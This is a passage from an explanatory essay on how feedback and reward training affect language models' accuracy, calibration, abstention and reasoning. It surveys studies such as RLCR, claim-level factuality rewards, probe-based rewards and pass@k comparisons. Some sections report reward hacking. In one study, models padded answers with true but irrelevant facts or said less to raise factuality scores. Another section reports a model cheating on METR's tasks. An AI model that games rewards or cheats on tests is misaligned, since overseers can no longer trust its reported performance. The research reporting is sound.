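$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established way of grading weather forecasts. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

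To see what this favours, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model therefore earns the most by stating a confidence of $q = p$. This earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.40.

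The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, this deliberate error could earn more than an honest answer even with the correctness term. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the deliberate error would earn 0.

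On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, about the same as the 63.0% for ordinary training, but its gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Training a separate model to predict which answers were right reduced the gap to 0.07, so most of this improvement was possible without changing the reward, though it required running two models. Prompting the ordinary model to reflect on its uncertainty only reduced the gap to 0.34.

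RLCR therefore made the model's stated confidence much more useful without making its individual answers more accurate. After training, a user can still use that confidence to gain some accuracy. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than under a simple majority vote.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

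No key exists for the biography of an obscure chemist, which may have many acceptable versions. One approach is to break the text into claims and check each of them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used automatic scores of this kind to sort a model's answers into better and worse ones, then trained on the pairs with DPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the check as a live reward:

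1. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, splits the answer into separate claims that someone could look up.
3. A program searches Google for evidence about each claim.
4. The larger model marks each claim as supported or unsupported by the search results.
5. The program turns the counts into a reward, and GRPO makes the answers that beat the average of four attempts more likely.

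The original version of this check took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

The natural reward is the share of claims that are true, but a model can raise that share by saying less. If it is sure of nine facts about the chemist and less sure of thirty others, it scores best by stating the nine. Chen and colleagues therefore used three terms:

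$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that are supported. The first term is close to the share of true claims, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and overall quality count. An answer with nine claims, all true, gets 0.90 from the first term, and one with 30 true claims out of 40 gets 0.73. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ narrows the gap from 0.17 to about 0.06, so the short answer still scores higher unless the bonus for detail is larger.

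In one of their comparisons, the answers did become less informative. They generated ten answers to each prompt and used the one with the highest share of true claims for supervised fine-tuning. The share of true claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Reinforcement learning produced another shortcut. In an early run, when the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

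| Reward | Share of claims that were true | True claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| True share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| True share and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| True share and quality ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail made answers longer and raised their measured accuracy, but it also filled them with true statements barely relevant to the question. The quality term fixed most of this. It also brings a kind of approval back into the reward, though the approval comes from a language model and has a small weight. Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

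DPO reached nearly the same share of true claims as reinforcement learning, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The DPO pairs were chosen without regard to quality, so this comparison changes both the training method and what was rewarded. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the true share is a fairer comparison, and its preference rate was 43.5%. So about a third of DPO's disadvantage in preference rate came from the training method and the rest from the missing quality term.

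Automatic checks produced all of these figures, with no human fact-checkers. The evaluation used the same general procedure as the reward, but with different models. The gain of 23 points in the share of true claims is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, but some of it may reflect wording that is easy for the checker to verify.

Later designs address omission more directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based partly on a checklist of facts that an answer should contain, so leaving one out lowers the reward. The checklist comes from verified statements that the base model can already make. Training therefore takes fewer resources, since it requires no search, and doesn't reward claims the model would have to guess. However, the model also gets no checklist reward for facts it never had.

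Checks on individual claims can cover a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the reasoning of the model being trained into sentences, uses a language model to check whether the supplied evidence supports each one, and adds the result to the reward for the final answer. The model being trained then gets useful feedback even when none of its attempts reaches the right answer.

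### Reading the reward from the model's activations

Searching the web for every claim is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) instead trained probes to predict whether a search would support a claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first labelled claims in answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B as supported or not. The researchers then trained the probes to reproduce those labels from Gemma's activations.

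During training, when the probes flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. The reward came mainly from other probes' estimates of whether the withdrawal or correction was good. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. The team put the cost of rewards for the first 300 steps at about \$3,800, and estimated that it would have been \$344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

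Gemma's hallucinations fell by 58% overall, but training the model directly accounts for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use.

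The model itself doesn't seem to have improved by saying less, since its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistake it makes consistently would count as a success. The researchers tried to limit this by auditing the labels by hand.

The probes also picked better corrections than Gemma did when it was asked to grade its own. With 256 candidates for each error, the gap was nearly 15 percentage points. Goodfire's shorter web account, *Features as Rewards*, gives possible reasons why a model might not use information it has. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent but made-up answers, or the model may check facts in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes.

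### When reasoning models make more factual errors

Developers have used right-or-wrong rewards mainly for mathematics and code, and the resulting reasoning models are often less accurate about other things. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers.

| Model | Share of claims that were true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
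| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ stated more true facts as well as more false ones, but R1 stated fewer true facts and more false ones. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. A reasoning model trained with their claim-level reward became more accurate, which supports this explanation and suggests that writing out reasoning isn't harmful by itself.

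Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. This may not be true of newer models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's later GPT-5 gave wrong answers 28.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for o3, while both answered about two-thirds of questions correctly.

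Part of the trouble is that the trained models abstain less often. Shi and colleagues trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable competition problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They then tested the models on problems with a necessary fact removed, and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" on 30% of one such set before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models fell to 1% or less. A drop is expected when every training problem has an answer, because "I don't know" then never earns a reward.

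Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised Qwen's abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by between zero and seven percentage points, depending on the test. The same 10% replacement failed on the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion weights and abstained on just 4% of unanswerable problems.

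Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, *AbstentionBench*, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing context. They report that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. This is limited evidence against checkable rewards, because the two models behind the figure, s1 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning, learned by imitating written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning.

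The same paper has more direct evidence from Tülu 3, whose developers published a version of the model after each training stage. Post-training as a whole made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions that lacked necessary context. But the last stage, which used verifiable rewards, reduced abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but don't say so. If so, the reward has damaged the models' reporting of such problems more than their ability to detect them, which would help explain the fairly quick recovery in Shi's experiment.

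### Errors in the check

A checker can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Wei and colleagues kept the same three-way reward but compared answers with the key using a simple set of rules instead of a language model. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining earned more reward on average than answering. A penalty for errors makes this problem worse, because the model is also penalized for correct answers that the checker rejects.

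Unit tests have the same weakness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks in which tests decide whether a model has fixed a bug in real software. The Decoder reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Although SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark and not a training reward, training on tasks like these would penalise correct programs.

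A check may also pass work that should fail. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR didn't consider the resulting figures robust. A training reward that counted such attempts as successes would teach the model to cheat.

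The answer key can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged about 87% of the changes to be correct. Some of the remaining problems were still solvable, so the model would have been rewarded for saying "I don't know" and not for solving them.

### Transfer beyond the checked tasks

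Accuracy gains carry over to new questions of the same kind. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but when Llama was given documents, the right-or-wrong reward also raised its accuracy on the three other sets of factual questions by 14 to 18 points. All of these tasks involve finding a short answer in a text. The gains shrink when the task changes, as they did for Damani's model after training on HotpotQA. TruthRL raised Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas SFT on the same factual questions cut it to 16.3%.

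Improvements in calibration seem to carry over to other tasks more readily than improvements in accuracy. On tasks other than HotpotQA, the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR was only about three points more accurate than the base model, but the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model. It was still overconfident, and could give high confidence to two contradictory answers.

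In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on unanswerable mathematics and then said "I don't know" to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, compared with 9% after ordinary training. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But the only answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so the model may also have started saying "I don't know" to factual questions it could have answered.

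## Does feedback add competence or select what the base model already had?

When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy on such questions rose from 40% to 63%. The training may have taught the model to do something new, or it may have raised the frequency of right answers that the model already gave sometimes. The formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests the second explanation, because it multiplies the old probability of each answer. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward of 1, the multiplier is at most about 7.4, so an answer that starts at one in a million ends at no more than about seven in a million.

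### How a rare answer can become a common one

That limit holds for one round of training against a fixed reference model. If developers use the newly trained model as the reference for another round, the multipliers compound, and after seven rounds the one-in-a-million answer has a probability of about 55%. Seven rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ have the same optimum as one round at about 0.07, so reducing the penalty for moving away from the reference has the same effect as adding rounds. Many recent training runs omit the penalty.

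Sampling usually limits what a real run can learn. If a run visits a question a thousand times and draws eight answers each time, it has less than a 1% chance of ever producing, and so rewarding, a right answer that the model gives one time in a million. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the useful question is whether a right answer is common enough to turn up.

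The formula also treats every answer separately, but a network uses the same weights for all problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 25% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Training on one-step problems, which it already solves 25% of the time, raises that rate to 71% with the same reward and $\beta$ as before. If that improvement carries over to every step of the long problem, the model will solve it in about 3% of attempts, often enough for further training to reinforce the correct answers.

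However, rewards are a slow way to teach an isolated fact. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. If a model gives each of the 365 possible dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday, a demonstration of the right date carries 8.5 bits. A right-or-wrong mark on one guess carries only about 0.03 bits on average, because the guess was almost certain to be wrong, and the model needs 365 guesses on average to hit the date. The most a right-or-wrong mark can carry on average is one bit, when the model is right half the time.

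A worked solution of 300 tokens carries 300 bits of information if the model gives each token a probability of 50%. Most of those bits concern wording, though, and the text doesn't mark the few that determine whether the answer is right. A reward depends only on the result, and a program can check thousands of attempts with little computation. Rewards are therefore better suited to improving skills the model can already use some of the time than to teaching it facts it lacks. This fits the finding that TruthRL taught models to decline questions without adding to what they could recall.

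### Counting what a model can reach

To tell new ability from more frequent success, researchers give each model many attempts at the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice researchers draw a larger number of samples $n$, count the $c$ right ones, and average this estimate over the problems:

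$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no right answer.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 80% of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| Trained model | 48% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

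On a single attempt, the model trained with feedback is almost ten times as likely as the base model to answer correctly. But when each model gets 32 attempts per problem, the base model solves more, because the model trained with feedback can no longer solve a fifth of the problems, which the base model still solves occasionally.

### Base models with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training with verifiable rewards. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually went ahead. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter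 base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
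| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled one-attempt accuracy on new problems and lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised one-attempt accuracy by three points and lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by more than four. The narrowing is slight at first and grows with longer training. It also doesn't occur with every algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems.

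These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the multiplier in the formula can't explain the result. Adding a small penalty lowered pass@128 further. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's helped a little but didn't close the gap. Yue and colleagues suggest that the cause is the limited range of text a model tries during training. Nearly all of it follows patterns learned in pretraining, and text far from those patterns is mostly nonsense that earns no reward.

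With enough guesses, a model can score well on pass@k by luck. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday uniformly at random has a pass@1 of 0.3% and a pass@1,024 of 94%. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for programs that must pass a battery of tests, which are also very hard to guess. Pass@k therefore works fairly well for reasoning, but a high pass@k on factual questions is much weaker evidence of what a model knows.

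The paper's stronger claim is that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models. On a competition with 30 problems, the trained Qwen solved 19, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. But part of the evidence compares likelihoods on only two problems, and in a sample of programming tasks the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't. In a later replication on Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the score rose by 2.1 points with one attempt and fell from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64. The last two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be due to a single problem.

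Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did score much higher, at every number of attempts, after supervised training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This is what we would expect from the information argument, because the worked solutions contain steps that the smaller model might almost never have written itself.

### A longer training run

One reply was that these training runs were too short or used tasks too close to what the base models already knew. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and periodically replaced the reference model. They argued that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's reasoning on subjects that pretraining had covered poorly.

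Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, then tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They compared the models question by question because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Testing the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, because a question it gets right only once in several thousand attempts may be solved in one test and not in the other. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and here there were far more losses.

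The same tests show how much feedback training helps a user who asks only once. On a hard puzzle about colouring graphs, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, and its starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On a few puzzles, ProRL kept its lead however many attempts the researchers allowed, so the rule has exceptions even in the study that argues for it.

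### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest exception in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language, which no model could have seen, for a puzzle game about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes. Qwen3-4B solved none of their test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward also failed, because every attempt scored 0.

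So they first rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model learned partial skills but still almost never wrote a program that passed every test. Then they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and by the end of training the model solved the whole set.

This doesn't quite show that reinforcement learning created an ability out of nothing. Failing 128 times on each of 100 test problems makes 12,800 failures, which implies only that the original success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. The argument about ten-step problems explains how partial credit can bridge such a gap. But for anyone using the model, a skill that goes from working once in many thousand attempts to working nearly every time is effectively new. Sun and colleagues also found that, in another set of tasks, trained models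 coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when the solution required a different kind of idea.

An experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, makes Yue's results and Sun's look less contradictory. Nobody outside a few companies knows exactly what data commercial base models were trained on, so the researchers pretrained small models themselves on generated word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

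On problems of two to ten operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in Yue's study. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve occasionally. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard raised it much less. Yue's mathematics benchmarks were mostly of a kind that pretraining covers well, which would leave little room for pass@k to grow.

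The model also needed some exposure to the subject matter in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story and varied how often simple examples of that story appeared in the pretraining text. When these examples made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to the new story. At 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

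Whether a model learns to combine skills seems to depend on whether it practises combining them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without ever seeing $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compose them, and this ability carried over to new settings. By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train mathematical skills separately, and models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills didn't reliably prepare a model for combined tasks.

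### Choosing the right method

Selection can itself make a model much more accurate. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) showed this with a small Qwen model and an artificial arithmetic in which symbols stand for numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suits one kind of problem.

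They fine-tuned one copy of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. All three got about 80% of short problems right. The third copy knew both methods but picked between them at random. Then came reinforcement learning on longer problems with nothing but a right-or-wrong reward:

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
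|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both, mixed at random | at least 95% |

Most of the mixed model's improvement came from learning to match the method to the problem, though it also got better at carrying out each method. None of the models developed a method missing from its demonstrations, including the two that badly needed one. The reward added information the demonstrations lacked about when to use each method, but the value of that information depended on what the demonstrations had supplied.

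Another result suggests that the starting model matters even more. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards unrelated to whether the answers were correct, including random rewards. The models' mathematics scores still rose substantially, but the same rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so the model can't have learned from them which answers were correct. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the effect as amplifying behaviour from pretraining. The training algorithm can strengthen whatever a model already does often, and Qwen's frequent behaviours happened to suit mathematics. So if a Qwen model improves after training with correct rewards, showing that it learned from their correctness requires a comparison with random rewards or a second model family. Much of the evidence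 on both sides, including most of Yue's, comes from Qwen models.

### The same data with and without a reward

The title of a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for the view that rewards teach skills better than demonstrations do. In one task, a card game, players combined the values of four cards to make 24. The models trained with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10, then were tested with them counting as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rule, while further supervised fine-tuning made it worse. However, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, because the original model didn't follow the required format.

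Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, report a similar contrast on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles:

| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

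Each demonstration in this experiment was a question and the letter of the right answer. The model learned to answer straight away and kept doing so during reinforcement learning, so it never practised the calculation. This is a reason to be cautious about demonstrations that leave out the reasoning. But the model trained only by reward was also the only one that wrote out its reasoning, so the comparison changes both the training method and whether the model reasons in writing.

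Results depend on the demonstrations used in supervised training. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000 mathematics problems with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, then tested each version on six benchmarks, allowing 256 attempts per problem. Supervised training kept or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six, whereas reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt and 55% with 256, compared with 36% and 67% for supervised training.

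*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite in models that use a search tool. On questions where the result of one search determined the next, reinforcement learning added a net four to those the model could solve, while imitating expert searches on the same training data removed a net four. Reinforcement learning added nothing on pure reasoning. These numbers are tiny and come from one 7-billion-parameter model and 200 training problems, but they suggest that a model gains more from trial and error when its actions bring in information it didn't have.

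*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) combines supervised training with reinforcement learning. A small Llama model that first learned the component skills from demonstrations, and then practised combining them for reward, scored 37% on unfamiliar combinations, while a model that learned directly from demonstrations of combined problems scored 10%. These comparisons don't support a general law that supervised training memorises, because the results depend too much on what the demonstrations contain and on whether one counts success at the first attempt or the two-hundredth.

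### The reward or the model's own text?

In the experiment on forgetting in *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT came entirely from training on the model's own text. They explain that many policies would do well on a new task, and training on the model's own text tends to reach one with a small KL divergence from the original model, so the model forgets less of what it knew.

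A model can't improve by training on its own text, though, unless something marks some of that text as better than the rest. In an unfiltered sample of the model's answers, each token appears, on average, as often as the model already predicts, so training on the sample can't lower the expected next-token loss.

The simplest mark is the correctness filter of rejection sampling, which is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. The basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights on average in the direction

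$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the change to the weights that makes the answer $y$ more likely. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out, and what remains is next-token training on the right ones. So SFT on filtered samples is the same as this algorithm, up to a scaling factor for each question, as long as the developers draw new samples after every update. More elaborate algorithms also push wrong answers down, which makes learning steadier.

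Developers often filter a model's answers once and then train for a long time on those that remain. In Chen and colleagues' tests on long factual answers, this raised the share of true claims much less than reinforcement learning with fresh answers did. But the reinforcement learning also used more samples and penalised poor answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to any one of these factors.

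On-policy distillation removes the correctness reward but still trains the model on text it generates. A small model, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own mistakes, but it gets a signal on every token instead of one score at the end.

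Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in its Qwen3 technical report (2025), starting from the same small model. Distillation gave better results on competition mathematics in about a tenth of the computing time. It also raised pass@64, which reinforcement learning left unchanged. Much of the improvement credited to reward may therefore come from the model practising on its own output with any informative signal. However, distillation needs a teacher that is already better, and that teacher must itself be trained. Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can be used even when there is no stronger model to copy.

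### Rewards during pretraining

If reinforcement learning mostly works with what pretraining supplies, one response is to use rewards in pretraining too, and Han and colleagues argue for using them from the start. They compare current practice with AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned from play alone and became the stronger player. They suspect that imitation also limits language models, because predicting human text leaves them with habits of reasoning that later training can't easily undo.

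Han and colleagues tested the idea by training Go programs on a small nine-by-nine board. A program that learned only from winning and losing won every game against one that imitated the top 100 human players. It also beat imitators that were then trained by reinforcement with a KL penalty for departing from their human style. It won 66% of games when the penalty was modest and 92% when it was five times as large. Han and colleagues say that both kinds of program could reach the same level of play without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the experiment is evidence about the penalty at least as much as about imitation.

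Reinforcement learning from scratch is much harder in language than in Go. A Go player on a small board has at most 82 choices at each turn, while a language model chooses among some 40,000 tokens, and random strings of tokens almost never answer a question. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial puzzles that use few symbols and then transferring the reasoning to language, but they haven't shown that this works.

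Accuracy about the world also depends on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. The rules of Go determine the best move, so a program can discover it by playing, but no amount of reasoning will reveal that Australia's capital is Canberra. Han and colleagues accept this distinction and would keep facts in a separate memory that the model learns to consult, but those facts would still have to come from text.

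A less radical version already has results. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe experiments at Meta that keep the ordinary corpus but change what the model does with it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program cuts a document into pieces of 128 tokens and gives the model everything before one of them.
2. The model writes several continuations of its own.
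3. A strong model that has already been through post-training rewrites the original piece.
4. The strong model also judges the candidates, which are the original, the rewrite and the new continuations.
5. Training favours the best candidate, either with a form of DPO that also pushes down the worst one or with next-token training on the winner alone.

Early on, the model's own continuations are poor, and it learns mainly from the original text and the rewrites. As the model improves, its continuations begin to beat them.

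The researchers applied this method to a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion weights. Compared with the same amount of further next-token training, it raised factuality scores by 36% and safety scores by 18.5%, both in relative terms. Judges preferred the resulting model's continuations in up to 86% of comparisons. Training from scratch with the method also improved quality and safety, but by smaller margins.

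These gains can't be attributed to reward alone, because the small model also learned from a much stronger one through the rewrites and the judgements. In that respect the method resembles distillation. The judge also checked the model's continuation for inaccuracies by comparing it with the human one, which it was instructed to assume was accurate. A model could therefore lose marks for correcting a popular misconception that the human writer had repeated.

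## Does feedback connect a model's states and words to the world?

A grader can mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true without deciding whether any of the model's internal states are about Canberra. The model might only produce strings that English speakers can read, with the readers connecting those strings to the city. Philosophers use the term "referential grounding" for whatever makes a word or an internal state about a particular thing. Some of them argue that training on human feedback can provide this grounding even if next-token training can't.

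### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, raised the problem in 1990 about AI systems that rearranged symbols according to rules. He compared them to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, so the person would never learn that one of the words stands for horses. Harnad thought that the symbols in these AI systems likewise had meaning only for the people who read them.

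In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. They imagined two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It can handle small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

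The octopus story now looks wrong as a prediction about performance. A chatbot trained on much of the web, including plenty of text about bears, can give sensible advice about them. But Bender and Koller's conclusion was about meaning, and a larger corpus only gives the octopus more messages without letting it see an island.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem, because a language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Training puts the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "dog" ends up near "puppy". These are still relations between words. Researchers also use "grounding" for links from a word to sensory images, to a database, or to the common ground between two people in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that all of these links connect one representation to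 another, without explaining how the second one connects to the world. Attaching a camera to a language model gives it more vectors, and how those connect to the world also has to be explained.

### How training could make a state refer

Their answer relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. The argument has four steps:

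1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, some process of selection gave it the function of doing so, and the system uses the information.
2. People who live in the world write the text that models train on, so a model's states can carry information about the world.
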